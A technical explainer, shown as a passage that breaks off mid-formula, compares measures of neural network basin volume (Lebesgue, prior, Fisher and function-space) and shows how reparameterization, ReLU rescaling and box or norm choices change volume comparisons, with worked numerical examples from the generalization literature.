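# Which measure should neural network basin volume use? Weight-space, prior, Fisher and function-space volumes compared

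## What basin volume is and why it needs a measure

Basin volume is the size of the region of parameter space in which a neural network keeps a low loss or nearly the same behaviour. Researchers have proposed it as a reason why trained networks generalize, meaning that they do well on data they weren't trained on. They suggest that networks that generalize sit in much larger regions than networks that only fit their training data, and that training tends to end up in the larger regions. Comparing regions requires a measure, which is a rule for assigning size, and reasonable measures can give different answers about which of two regions is larger.

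### Weights, loss and basins

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which are its weights and biases (often just "the weights"). Fixing all $n$ of them fixes the function, which might take an image and return a probability for each possible label. Parameter space is the $n$-dimensional space whose points are the possible settings of those numbers. Even a small network's parameter space has many dimensions, such as 269,722 for a small image classifier trained in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019).

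Training lowers the loss, which measures the network's errors on the training examples. For a classifier, the loss is usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This loss is close to zero when $p$ is close to 1 for every example. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, computing each step from a few randomly chosen examples.

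Many points in parameter space have near-zero training loss but perform very differently on new data. Huang and colleagues showed this by "poisoning" the training with an added loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary training produced a network with 97.1% test accuracy and poisoned training produced one with 28.2%, though both classified every training image correctly. Low training loss therefore can't explain why ordinary training ends at the better network. Basin volume is one possible explanation.

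A basin is the region around a trained network in which the loss stays below some cutoff. Huang and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.1 and counted points in the "neighborhood" of the network, but didn't specify how far the neighbourhood reaches. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, defined the region more precisely as every point that a straight line from the trained network can reach without crossing the cutoff. They also proposed a stricter test than loss, the KL neighbourhood, which is the region where the network's outputs stay close to those of the original network, as measured by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another). This test is stricter because two networks with low training loss can still disagree on unfamiliar inputs, whereas networks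 in a small KL neighbourhood can't disagree much on the inputs used to compute the average.

The word "basin" can also mean a basin of attraction, a term from dynamical systems. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (Wu, Zhu and E, 2017) uses it for the set of starting points from which training flows to a given minimum. This set can include points with very high loss, whereas basin volume concerns only the low-loss region. Any claim that the sizes of the two are linked needs its own evidence.

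### Why size might matter

The older argument is about how precisely the weights must be stated. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber observed that the weights at a "sharp" minimum must be given to many digits, while those at a "flat" one can be rounded. Their later article *Flat Minima* (1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. A weight that can be rounded takes fewer bits to describe. If it can lie anywhere between 0 and 16, specifying it to within an interval of width 1 takes 4 bits, because there are 16 such intervals, while an interval of width 2 takes 3 bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber applied this to all the weights at once. They fitted a box around the network, with edges parallel to the weight axes and tolerable error throughout, and took minus the logarithm of its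 volume (up to a constant) as the number of bits needed to describe the weights. The principle of minimum description length is to choose the explanation that takes the fewest bits to state, which here is the network in the larger box.

The other argument is based on guess and check, a procedure that draws weights at random until one draw fits the training data. A region that holds a share $p$ of the probability turns up once in $1/p$ draws on average, so larger regions usually turn up first. In high dimensions, small differences in width can produce enormous differences in volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that a minimum twice as flat along each of $N$ parameters has $2^N$ times the volume. Even a region only 10% wider in each of 269,722 directions has more than $10^{11{,}000}$ times the volume. On the house-number task, Huang and colleagues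 estimated that the basins of good minima had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those of bad ones.

Together, these ideas give the volume hypothesis, which is that training finds weights that generalize well because they fill most of the volume of weights that fit the training data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed it in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* after finding that guess and check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples.

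The hypothesis combines a claim about parameter space with a claim about training, and each needs separate support. For parameter space, *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range, subject only to fitting the data, generalize if there is enough data and a smaller network can explain what generated it. The evidence on training is less clear, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes experimental tests with opposite outcomes.

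Researchers also differ over which volume to measure. Pakman and colleagues mean the total volume of all weights that fit the training data and generalize well, which they distinguish from work on the volume of low-training-loss basins. The difference matters because, as Fan and colleagues note, individual basins can be small if there are many of them.

### Measures and changes of coordinates

None of these volumes means anything until someone has chosen a measure: a rule that assigns a size to each region, in such a way that the sizes of non-overlapping pieces add up to the size of the whole. Length, area and ordinary volume are measures, and the $n$-dimensional version is called Lebesgue volume. A probability distribution is a measure too. The measures that matter here mostly have a density, a function $\rho$ that gives the size per unit of Lebesgue volume near each point $\theta$. The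 measure of a region $R$ is then

$$\mu(R) = \int_R \rho(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

Lebesgue volume has $\rho = 1$ everywhere. A bell-shaped density centred on zero gives regions near the origin a large weight and distant regions almost none.

Density 1 sounds like the neutral choice, but it is neutral only relative to a set of coordinates, and people change the coordinates of their models all the time. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, give two everyday cases: storing a positive quantity as its logarithm, and replacing a vector of weights by a length and a direction. Either is a reparameterization, an invertible smooth map $\psi = \varphi(\theta)$ from the old coordinates to new ones that describe the same networks. Let $J(\theta)$ be the Jacobian matrix, the table of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect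 to the old. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the map stretches or shrinks volume near $\theta$, so the Lebesgue volume of the region in the new coordinates is

$$\mathrm{vol}(\varphi(R)) = \int_R \left|\det J(\theta)\right| d\theta .$$

If the factor is the same everywhere, as it is when only the units of the weights change, all volumes scale by the same amount and the relative volumes of regions stay the same. If the factor varies from place to place, those relative volumes may change.

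Which of two regions has the larger volume can depend on how the network is parameterized, even with a single positive weight $w$. Suppose the loss stays below the cutoff in region A, where $w$ runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and in region B, where it runs from 9 to 11. We can describe the same networks by $u = \ln w$, so that the program stores $u$ and computes $e^u$ wherever it used $w$. The Jacobian is $du/dw = 1/w$, which integrates to $\ln 3$ over A and $\ln(11/9)$ over B.

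| Region | Range of w | Width in w | Range of u | Width in u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.00 | −0.69 to 0.41 | 1.10 |
| B | 9 to 11 | 2.00 | 2.20 to 2.40 | 0.20 |

B is twice as wide as A in $w$, but A is 5.5 times as wide as B in $u$, even though switching from $w$ to $u$ changes neither the networks nor their losses.

The precision argument also reverses when the coordinate changes from $w$ to $u$. Region B tolerates an error of 1 in either direction and A only 0.5, so on an evenly spaced grid of $w$ values B takes one bit less to specify. But B's error of 1 is 10% of a weight of 10, while A's error of 0.5 is 50% of a weight of 1. On a grid evenly spaced in $u$, where neighboring weights differ by a constant ratio, A takes about two and a half fewer bits. Both grids are reasonable, and the second resembles floating-point, the format computers usually use to store weights,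 which keeps roughly constant relative precision.

A measure can give the same volumes in any coordinates. Someone working in $u$ can keep using width in $w$ by giving it the density $e^u$ instead of 1, and integrating $e^u$ over the two ranges of $u$ returns 1 and 2, as before. The ranking flips only when someone uses density 1 in $w$ and then density 1 in $u$, which swaps one measure for another without saying so. Kristiadi and colleagues trace a family of inconsistencies to researchers leaving the geometry of parameter space implicit and then losing it when the coordinates change. Converting the density correctly removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't settle whether to use the measure that is uniform in $w$ or the one that is uniform in $u$.

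### Symmetry

A reparameterization connects two parameter spaces so that each setting of the weights in one has exactly one counterpart in the other. A symmetry, by contrast, moves the weights within a single parameter space without changing the network's function, so several points in that space give the same function. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, is a symmetry. So is doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit, which passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero, and halving the weights that lead out of it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this kind of rescaling to prove that low-loss regions in ReLU networks can have infinite Lebesgue volume.

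The literature uses "reparameterization" loosely. For instance, *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) introduces the ReLU rescaling, which is a symmetry, as a way to "re-parameterize" a network. The distinction matters because a measure can be unchanged by a symmetry and still change under reparameterization. Lebesgue volume stays the same when two hidden units are swapped, since the swap only relabels axes, but replacing $w$ with $\ln w$ reversed the order of A and B.

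### Why volumes come as logarithms

Scherlis and Belrose estimated that a random draw from the initialization distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model, has about a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of landing within 0.01 nats of KL divergence of the trained model (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Ordinary number formats can't represent a probability this small, but its logarithm is easy to handle. Minus the base-2 logarithm is about 1.2 billion, which is the number of bits needed to locate the region of weights that meet the KL threshold.

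Logarithms also turn products over directions into sums. *Hessian and Basin volume*, an introductory forum post, works through the simplest case. Near a minimum, approximate the loss by a bowl whose curvature in the $i$-th principal direction is $\lambda_i$. The loss then climbs by an amount $T$ at a distance $\sqrt{2T/\lambda_i}$ from the bottom, the basin is an ellipsoid with those radii, and

$$\log V = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log \lambda_i .$$

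Each direction adds its own term, and the constant cancels when we compare basins of the same network with the same cutoff. A direction with zero curvature makes the plain volume $V$ infinite, and real networks usually have such directions. The post suggests fixing this by weighting volume by the initialization distribution, which changes the measure.

### Four candidates

Huang and colleagues ended their paper by asking how to define "volume" correctly in a space where rescaling the parameters makes no difference. There are four main candidate definitions.

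Lebesgue volume counts every unit cube of weight space equally. Prior-weighted volume is the probability that weights drawn from a prior fall in the region. The prior is a distribution over weights fixed before seeing the data, often the initialization distribution. Fisher volume, also called Jeffreys volume, counts each point in proportion to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix describes how fast the network's output distribution changes as the weights change. Function probability, written $P(f)$, is the total prior probability of all weight settings that implement the function $f$ on a stated set of inputs, wherever those settings lie in weight space.

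Choosing among these candidates raises two questions. The first is whether a useful volume must stay the same under reparameterization, or whether the coordinates used in training should take priority. The second is whether training lands in regions in proportion to their volume, and under which measure. In the one-weight example, drawing $w$ uniformly from a range covering both regions lands in B twice as often as in A, while drawing $u$ uniformly lands in A 5.5 times as often as in B. SGD doesn't sample uniformly in either coordinate, so only evidence about how it moves can show which measure, if any, predicts where it ends up.

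## How reparameterization changes volumes

Storing one weight as its logarithm reversed which of two regions is larger. Dinh and colleagues showed that common architectures allow far bigger changes. They used two arguments that are easy to confuse, one from symmetry and one from reparameterization. Symmetry and reparameterization cause different problems for volume, and fixing the symmetry problem often leaves the reparameterization problem unsolved.

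### Rescaling two layers

Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. Call its first-layer weights $\theta_1$ and its second-layer weights $\theta_2$, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ of each. For any positive $\alpha$, a ReLU unit satisfies

$$\max(0, \alpha z) = \alpha \max(0, z).$$

Multiplying all the first-layer weights by $\alpha$ therefore multiplies every hidden unit's output by $\alpha$, and dividing the second-layer weights by $\alpha$ cancels this exactly. The map

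$$T_\alpha : (\theta_1, \theta_2) \mapsto (\alpha\theta_1,\ \alpha^{-1}\theta_2)$$

changes the weights and leaves the function alone. It does change volume. It stretches $n_1$ directions by $\alpha$ and shrinks $n_2$ directions by the same factor, so it multiplies the volume of any region by $\alpha^{n_1 - n_2}$.

The two layers of a real network rarely have the same number of weights. A small classifier for 28-by-28-pixel images might have 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 10 outputs, which gives $n_1 = 784 \times 128 = 100{,}352$ and $n_2 = 128 \times 10 = 1{,}280$. With $\alpha = 1.1$, the factor is

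$$1.1^{\,100{,}352 - 1{,}280} = 1.1^{\,99{,}072} \approx 10^{4101}.$$

The loss stays below the cutoff in some small region around the trained network. Applying $T_{1.1}$ to every point in that region produces a region around the rescaled network with exactly the same losses and $10^{4101}$ times the volume. Yet the two networks at the centres give the same output for every input, so they generalize equally well.

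If the network has biases, the hidden biases must also be multiplied by $\alpha$, like the first-layer weights, while the output biases don't change. This adds 128 to the exponent of $\alpha$ in this example and raises the volume factor to about $10^{4106}$.

*Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. A network with 2 inputs, 64 hidden units and 2 outputs was trained to classify points on concentric circles. The experimenters then rescaled it with values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 10 and measured its sharpness, meaning how far the loss rises when the weights shift a little. With two common ways of choosing the shift, SAM and ASAM, sharpness drifted from its value at $\alpha = 1$, although the function never changed. The paper's own measure stayed roughly constant. Volume would have changed much more than sharpness did, because the exponent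 for this network is 64, so a region grows by a factor of $10^{128}$ across that range.

### Why every minimum has infinite volume

The same map can be used to prove that the whole low-loss region around any minimum of such a network has infinite Lebesgue volume, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero. Some box around the minimum, with volume $v$, is small enough that the loss stays below the cutoff throughout the box and the first layer is never zero. Every image of the box under $T_\alpha$ has the same losses as the box. Changing $\alpha$ continuously from 1 connects the box to each image through points with those same losses, so they all belong to one connected low-loss region.

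The image has volume $v\alpha^{n_1 - n_2}$. This volume grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases if $n_1 > n_2$, or as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero if $n_1 < n_2$.

If $n_1 = n_2$, every image has volume $v$, so the proof requires infinitely many images that don't overlap. Suppose the largest first-layer weight at the center of the box is 1 in absolute value, and the box extends 0.1 to either side. The largest first-layer weight is then between 0.9 and 1.1 everywhere in the box. Applying $T_\alpha$ with $\alpha = 2.5$ moves that range to between 2.25 and 2.75, which is entirely above the original range. Each further application multiplies the range by 2.5 again, so no two images overlap. The region therefore has volume at least $v + v + v + \cdots$, which is infinite.

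Every minimum is then equally flat by this definition, so the volume of the whole connected region can't be used to rank them. One alternative is to measure only a local piece, such as the part reachable in a straight line from the trained network. Fan and colleagues calculated this for a model with two weights whose output depends only on their product. If the product may vary by 20% either side of 1, the reachable area is about 0.68, whether the network is at $(1, 1)$ or at $(3, 1/3)$. They thought this might make basin volume more robust than other flatness measures, but weren't sure the result would hold in higher dimensions.

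Rescaling generally changes the volume of the reachable region. $T_\alpha$ takes straight lines to straight lines and preserves the loss, so it maps the reachable region of the original network exactly onto that of the rescaled one, and multiplies its volume by $\alpha^{n_1 - n_2}$, as it does for any other region. The volume stays the same in the two-weight model only because each layer has one weight, which makes the exponent zero. In the image classifier the factor is still $10^{4101}$. In most of their experiments, Fan and colleagues scaled each random perturbation to the size of the weights it acts on, a standard correction for this problem.

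Plain volume by itself gives no reason to prefer the typical copy of a network to a lopsided, rescaled one, even though training seems to lead away from lopsided networks. Zhang and colleagues rescaled networks partway through training and found that their flatness soon returned to a typical value as training continued.

### How curvature changes with the coordinates

The second argument replaces the coordinates of the whole space. Let $\psi = \varphi(\theta)$ be the new coordinates and $J$ the Jacobian matrix of the map. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures $\lambda_i$ that set the radii of the ellipsoid around a minimum. Differentiating the loss twice in the new coordinates gives two terms. One contains the old Hessian, and the other contains the slope of the loss multiplied by the curvature of the map. At a minimum the slope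 is zero, so the second term vanishes and leaves

$$\hat H = J^{-\top} H J^{-1}, \qquad \det \hat H = \frac{\det H}{(\det J)^2}.$$

The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to $(\det H)^{-1/2}$, where $\det H$ is the product of the eigenvalues. Changing coordinates therefore multiplies the estimated volume by $|\det J|$, consistent with the change-of-variables rule.

In the one-weight example, reparameterization changes which minimum is flatter. Region A, centred on $w = 1$, is half as wide as region B, centred on $w = 10$, so with bowl-shaped losses its curvature is four times B's. Switching to the coordinate $u = \ln w$ multiplies the curvature at each minimum by $w^2$. A's curvature stays at 4 and B's rises from 1 to 100, so B goes from four times flatter than A to 25 times sharper.

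In a ReLU network, the loss doesn't change as $\alpha$ varies, so the Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue at every minimum with nonzero layers. Its determinant is therefore zero, and the ellipsoid is infinitely long. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar et al., 2026) multiplies only the nonzero eigenvalues, which measures volume with the symmetry directions left out. The result is finite, but rescaling can still change it. For the loss $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$, the one nonzero eigenvalue is 4 at $(1, 1)$ and about 18.2 at $(3, 1/3)$, although both settings give the same product.

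Statisticians run into the same problem when they use the Hessian to express uncertainty about the weights. The Laplace approximation replaces the distribution of plausible weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained network and sets its width from the curvature. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* that the Gaussian's shape then depends on which of many equivalent weight settings the optimizer reached.

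### Making a chosen minimum flatter

If we can choose coordinates freely, we can flatten one minimum without changing the others. Dinh and colleagues built a map that acts only inside a ball of radius $\delta$ around a chosen point. It stretches or shrinks an inner ball of radius $\hat r$ to a new radius $\rho$, and compresses or stretches the surrounding shell to fit. This multiplies the volume of a basin inside the inner ball by $(\rho/\hat r)^n$, while a basin outside the outer ball keeps its volume. The map has kinks at the two radii, but smoothing them doesn't affect the argument.

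They also plotted a one-dimensional family of maps,

$$\eta = \left(|\theta - \hat\theta|^2 + b\right)^a (\theta - \hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the chosen point, $b \geq 0$ and $a > -\tfrac12$. Suppose two minima have equal curvature, one at $\hat\theta$ and the other 3 units away. With $a = -0.25$ and $b = 0.01$, the first becomes 10 times flatter and the second about 12 times sharper. Choosing a different $\hat\theta$ would reverse their positions.

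These maps don't change any prediction the network makes, so they can't change how well it generalizes. Dinh and colleagues concluded that a claimed link between flatness and generalization means nothing until someone specifies the parameterization. This doesn't rule out that flatness is useful, since volume in the coordinates people actually train in could still predict generalization, but someone would have to explain why those coordinates matter.

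### What an affine map leaves alone

An affine change of coordinates, $\psi = A\theta + c$ with $A$ an invertible matrix, has the same Jacobian everywhere, so it multiplies every volume by the constant $|\det A|$ and leaves the ratio of any two volumes unchanged. Kristiadi and colleagues give the example $\psi = 3\theta$ with the loss $\sum_i \theta_i^2$, where the determinant of the Hessian falls from $2^d$ to $(2/9)^d$ for $d$ weights. With a million weights, this map makes every region $3^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{477{,}121}$ times as large, so a single basin's volume means little without its units.

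They also trained image classifiers with SGD and with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues). The trace was 1,531.8 at SGD's minimum and 1,929.8 at Adam's. Expressing SGD's minimum in the coordinates $\psi = \theta/2$ raised its trace to 6,143.7, well above Adam's, without affecting accuracy. However, this compares SGD's minimum in the new coordinates with Adam's in the old ones. The same change would also multiply Adam's trace by four, to about 7,719, so SGD's minimum would still be flatter. The example shows the danger of mixing coordinates, but it doesn't show that halving the weights can reorder minima.

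Rescaling a weight axis can change which of two minima has the larger trace, but not which has the larger volume. Suppose two minima have curvatures $(4, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ along two weight axes. The traces are 5 and 4, so the first looks sharper. Doubling the scale of the first axis divides the curvature along it by four. The traces become 2 and 3.25, so the second now looks sharper. The determinants go from 4 and 3 to 1 and 0.75, so their ratio stays the same, and so does the ratio of the volumes.

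The affine map $T_\alpha$ changed a volume by a factor of $10^{4101}$, but if it were used as a change of coordinates, it would multiply every volume by that same factor and leave all the ratios intact. The rescaling argument uses $T_\alpha$ as a symmetry, which moves one network to another point in the same space while every other network stays where it was. The local region around the moved network can then be compared with the regions around the others. The rescaling argument therefore needs only a linear map, whereas the reparameterization argument needs a map that changes volume by different factors in different places.

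For the same reason, a measure can be invariant to one kind of reparameterization but not another. Several researchers have designed flatness measures that don't change when whole layers are rescaled, but Zhang and colleagues note that some of them can still change when individual hidden units are rescaled. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure based on the spread of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which is invariant to layer rescaling but, as the paper acknowledges, not to nonlinear reparameterization.

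### Small stretches in many dimensions

A nonlinear map might seem harmless if its stretch barely varies. With many weights, it isn't. Suppose the map stretches each weight by an average factor $s_A$ around minimum A and $s_B$ around minimum B (the relevant average is the geometric mean). For small basins, the ratio of A's volume to B's is then multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{s_A}{s_B}\right)^{n}.$$

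If the stretch is 1% larger around A and there are a million weights, this is $1.01^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{4321}$.

Even an ordinary reparameterization can greatly change the ratio of two basins' volumes. Storing positive weights as logarithms stretches each by $1/w$, so in a network with a million weights, if B's weights are 1% larger than A's, A gains a factor of $10^{4321}$ over B. A map that widens half the weights around A and narrows the other half could leave the ratio nearly unchanged, but the stretches must cancel almost exactly, since a remaining difference of one part in a million per weight still multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

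Huang and colleagues estimated that the volumes of good and bad minima differ by 10,000 orders of magnitude. By the same arithmetic, spreading that gap evenly over 269,722 parameters gives a difference in width of about 9% per parameter. A change of coordinates that stretched the surroundings of the bad minima by 9% more per parameter would cancel the gap. This doesn't make the estimate wrong, and there is no reason to expect an everyday reparameterization to favour bad minima so consistently. But the size of a volume ratio is poor evidence that the ratio would survive a change of coordinates.

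### A measured case

Weight normalization, which people use to speed up training, is the length-and-direction reparameterization, with $s$ as the length and $v$ supplying only the direction:

$$w = s\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Kristiadi and colleagues tested what it does to the Laplace estimate of a model's evidence, which is the probability the model gives to the data when averaged over the prior. Statisticians use evidence to choose between models. The Laplace estimate of its logarithm is

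$$\log Z \approx -\mathcal{L}(\theta^*) + \log p(\theta^*) + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac12 \log\det H,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, $\theta^*$ the trained weights, $p$ the prior density and $d$ the number of parameters. The last two terms are the log volume of the Gaussian bump, so the formula combines how well the network fits with how much room it has.

They trained a network with one hidden layer on 150 noisy points from a sine curve and computed the estimate in the ordinary weights. They then rewrote the same network with weight normalization and computed the estimate again.

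| Coordinates | Log evidence | Minus the loss | Remaining terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | −212.7 ± 3.4 | −143.4 ± 0.0 | −69.3 ± 3.4 |
| Weight normalization | −227.1 ± 3.6 | −143.4 ± 0.0 | −83.7 ± 3.6 |

The fit is identical, so the whole difference of 14.4 in the natural log comes from the remaining terms. That is a factor of about 1.8 million, enough to change which of two models looks better.

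Kristiadi and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The determinant of the Hessian changes with the coordinates, and weight normalization adds parameters, turning a vector of $k$ weights into $k + 1$ numbers without letting the network do more than before. A strict reparameterization keeps the number of coordinates the same, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of stretching from the effect of adding parameters. The extra parameters also bring back the problem of infinite volume, because multiplying $v$ by any positive number leaves $w$ unchanged. Kristiadi and colleagues add that the estimate stays the same if one carries the original geometry through the change of coordinates.

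The Laplace estimate was already known to depend on coordinates. MacKay (1998), in *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation*, compared two sets of coordinates for models whose parameters are probabilities, and found that the traditional choice, the probabilities themselves, was not the best. For example, suppose a coin lands heads ten times out of ten, and the prior on its probability of heads, $p$, is uniform. The exact evidence is $1/11$, or about 0.091, in any coordinates. In terms of $p$, the likelihood is highest at $p = 1$, the edge of the allowed range, so there is no bowl to fit. In terms of the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the peak is in the interior and the Laplace estimate is 0.084. MacKay treated the dependence on coordinates as a reason to choose them well, and here the exact answer shows which choice is better. Basin volume has no exact answer to check against until someone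 chooses a measure.

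## The case for plain weight-space volume

The simplest measure is Lebesgue volume in the network's own weights. This volume depends on the coordinates, but the programmer has already chosen coordinates by writing the network in terms of certain weights. SGD takes its steps in those weights, and researchers who test robustness usually add noise to them. Running SGD in different coordinates changes the training run. At $w = 10$, a small gradient step in $\ln w$ moves $w$ 100 times as far as a step in $w$ with the same learning rate. Anyone who measures volume in $\ln w$ for a network trained in $w$ therefore needs to justify that choice.

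Lebesgue volume is also the only measure, up to a constant factor, that gives a region the same size wherever it sits in weight space. Using any other density adds the assumption that some places count more than others.

### Flat minima and uniform draws

*Flat Minima* used plain weight-space volume in the original definition of a flat minimum, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured the box they fitted around a network the same way. They presented it as an advantage that their method needs no "good" prior over weights, although it does assume a prior over input-output functions.

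They also trained networks to have large boxes by adding a penalty for small boxes to the training error. One test was a noisy two-class problem with 200 training examples, where the lowest possible error rate is 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while ten trained with the penalty were at most 0.25 points above it. So volume in the ordinary weights can be a useful training target on a small problem, though the experiment didn't compare it with volume under any other measure.

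Plain volume is also a probability if the weights start out uniform in a box. When each weight is equally likely to be anywhere between $-c$ and $c$, the chance of landing in a region $R$ inside the box is

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(R)}{(2c)^n}.$$

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, use guess and check, which relies on the share of draws that fit the training data being proportional to the volume of the weights that fit. Scherlis and Belrose express the same relationship in terms of description length. The description length of a region is the log volume of the box the weights are drawn from minus the log volume of the region. For a fixed box, a region with more volume therefore has a higher probability and a shorter description.

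### The poisoning experiment

Huang and colleagues applied plain volume to a six-layer network on a toy spiral problem and to a convolutional network, ResNet-18, on photographs of house numbers. By changing how strongly the poisoning term counted, they produced minima with a range of test accuracies. From each minimum they moved in 3,000 random directions until the loss reached 0.1, and estimated the volume as

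$$V = \omega_n\, \mathbb{E}[r^n],$$

where $r$ is the distance travelled and $\omega_n$ is the volume of the $n$-dimensional unit ball. Volume fell along with test accuracy on both tasks, and the gap of at least 10,000 orders of magnitude on house numbers comes from this estimate.

The ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gap. Scherlis and Belrose found that this estimator gives, with high probability, a volume millions of orders of magnitude too small, because random directions rarely line up with a basin's long axes. Suppose an ellipsoid in 269,722 dimensions has radius 1 along half its axes and 10 along the other half. Nearly every random direction gives a radius close to 1.41, but a ball with the ellipsoid's true volume has radius 3.16, so the estimate is more than 90,000 orders of magnitude too low. The ranking can still be correct if the error is similar for both minima.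 After improving the sampling, Scherlis and Belrose did find a smaller volume for a poisoned network, though they weighted volume by a Gaussian.

### Infinite volume in practice

Plain volume can be infinite. The rescaling argument proves this for the whole low-loss region of a ReLU network, and Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume can be infinite even when only the points that a straight line can reach are counted. They used small images of handwritten digits, and several pixels were never used in the validation set. The weights leading from those pixels have no effect on the outputs, however large they become, so a straight line along any of them never leaves the region. A network with 64 pixels, 64 hidden units and 10 outputs has 4,810 parameters, as theirs does, and each unused pixel leaves 64 of those parameters free.

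Averaging over random directions gives a finite estimate even when the volume is infinite, because a random direction almost surely changes some weights that matter, which makes every measured radius finite. Fan and colleagues note that their estimates almost always increase with the number of directions, and they compare only relative sizes.

Unused pixels are fairly harmless. The same weights are free in every network evaluated on those images, so we can leave them out and compare volumes in the rest. Dead units are harder to handle. If a ReLU unit's input is negative for every image, its output is always zero and the weights leading out of it are free. In another network with the same architecture, that unit may be active and those weights may matter. The two networks then have no common set of free weights to leave out.

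### Boxes, norms and normalized weights

Restricting the weights to a box makes every volume finite. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, point out that no uniform prior exists on an infinite set, so they use a box or a sphere in each layer. But someone must choose the size of the box, and that choice can change the networks' relative volumes. Suppose network A has one dead unit whose ten outgoing weights can take any value in the box, while network B has no free weights and a region that fits inside the box. Doubling the box's width doubles the range of each free weight, which multiplies A's volume relative to B's by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. With 100 such dead units, the factor is about $10^{301}$.

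The size of the box makes no difference when the region is defined by the labels a ReLU network picks, because multiplying a layer by a positive constant doesn't change them. Peleg and Hein therefore got similar test accuracies from guess and check whether they drew weights from $[-1, 1]$ or $[-0.2, 0.2]$. SGD was much more sensitive, with an average test accuracy of 83.6% when it started from the wider box and 96.3% with a better-scaled start. Two boxes can therefore give the same volume shares and very different training results. The volume shares do depend on the box if a loss cutoff defines the region, because larger weights make correct answers more confident and lower the loss.

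Another repair is to fix the norm (length) of the weight vector. This confines the weights to a sphere, which has zero $n$-dimensional volume, so we measure area instead. Area on the sphere counts every direction equally. A box reaches $\sqrt{n}$ times as far towards a corner as along an axis, so it has $n^{n/2}$ times as much volume per unit of solid angle in the corner direction. For 100 weights that factor is $10^{100}$. Compared with the sphere, the box strongly favours networks whose weights are all about the same size over networks with a few large weights.

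The norm can be fixed for the whole weight vector or for each layer separately. Fixing only the whole vector's norm leaves the layer-rescaling symmetry in place. For example, if the two layers of a ReLU network have norms 3 and 1, rescaling can change these to 1 and 3 without changing the function or the total norm. Fixing each layer's norm removes this symmetry but gives a different measure.

Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, go further and normalize the weights to remove all the symmetries. They confirm that flatness correlates with generalization in the resulting torus-shaped space. This is good evidence for a normalized volume, but it doesn't support density 1 in the original weights.

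In most of their experiments, Fan and colleagues applied a lighter correction called filter normalization, which Huang and colleagues also used to plot loss surfaces. It scales each random change to a weight by the norm of the filter (the group of weights) that contains the weight. Fan and colleagues explain that they don't scale by the individual weight because a weight of zero would then never move, and its direction would seem infinitely flat.

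Measuring distances in units of filter norm divides the Lebesgue volume by each filter's norm once for every weight in that filter. In a network with 235,000 weights, increasing every filter's norm by 1% divides the normalized volume of an otherwise identical region by about $10^{1015}$. The units also differ between trained networks, so the same region can have different volumes depending on which network's filter norms are used.

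### Counting the settings a computer can store

Finite precision seems to avoid these choices. A computer can store only finitely many values for each weight, so we could count weight settings instead of measuring volume. The count is always finite, and relabeling the settings can't change it.

Plain weight-space volume works well when every weight is either $+1$ or $-1$, because each setting of the weights counts once and nobody has to choose a box or a norm. In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) estimate how many settings of such networks give each value of the loss. A single-layer network with 100 weights has $2^{100}$ settings, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and the counts for all the loss values add up to that total. Pakman and colleagues do the same for image classifiers with up to 151,862 parameters.

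Most networks use floating-point weights, and counting those doesn't give Lebesgue volume. A floating-point number has the form

$$|w| = 2^e(1 + m),$$

where $e$ is a whole number and $m$ takes $2^{p-1}$ evenly spaced values from 0 up to just below 1. The precision $p$ is 24 in the common 32-bit format. Between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ there are therefore $2^{p-1}$ numbers, with a spacing of $2^{e-(p-1)}$. The density of representable numbers is one divided by the spacing:

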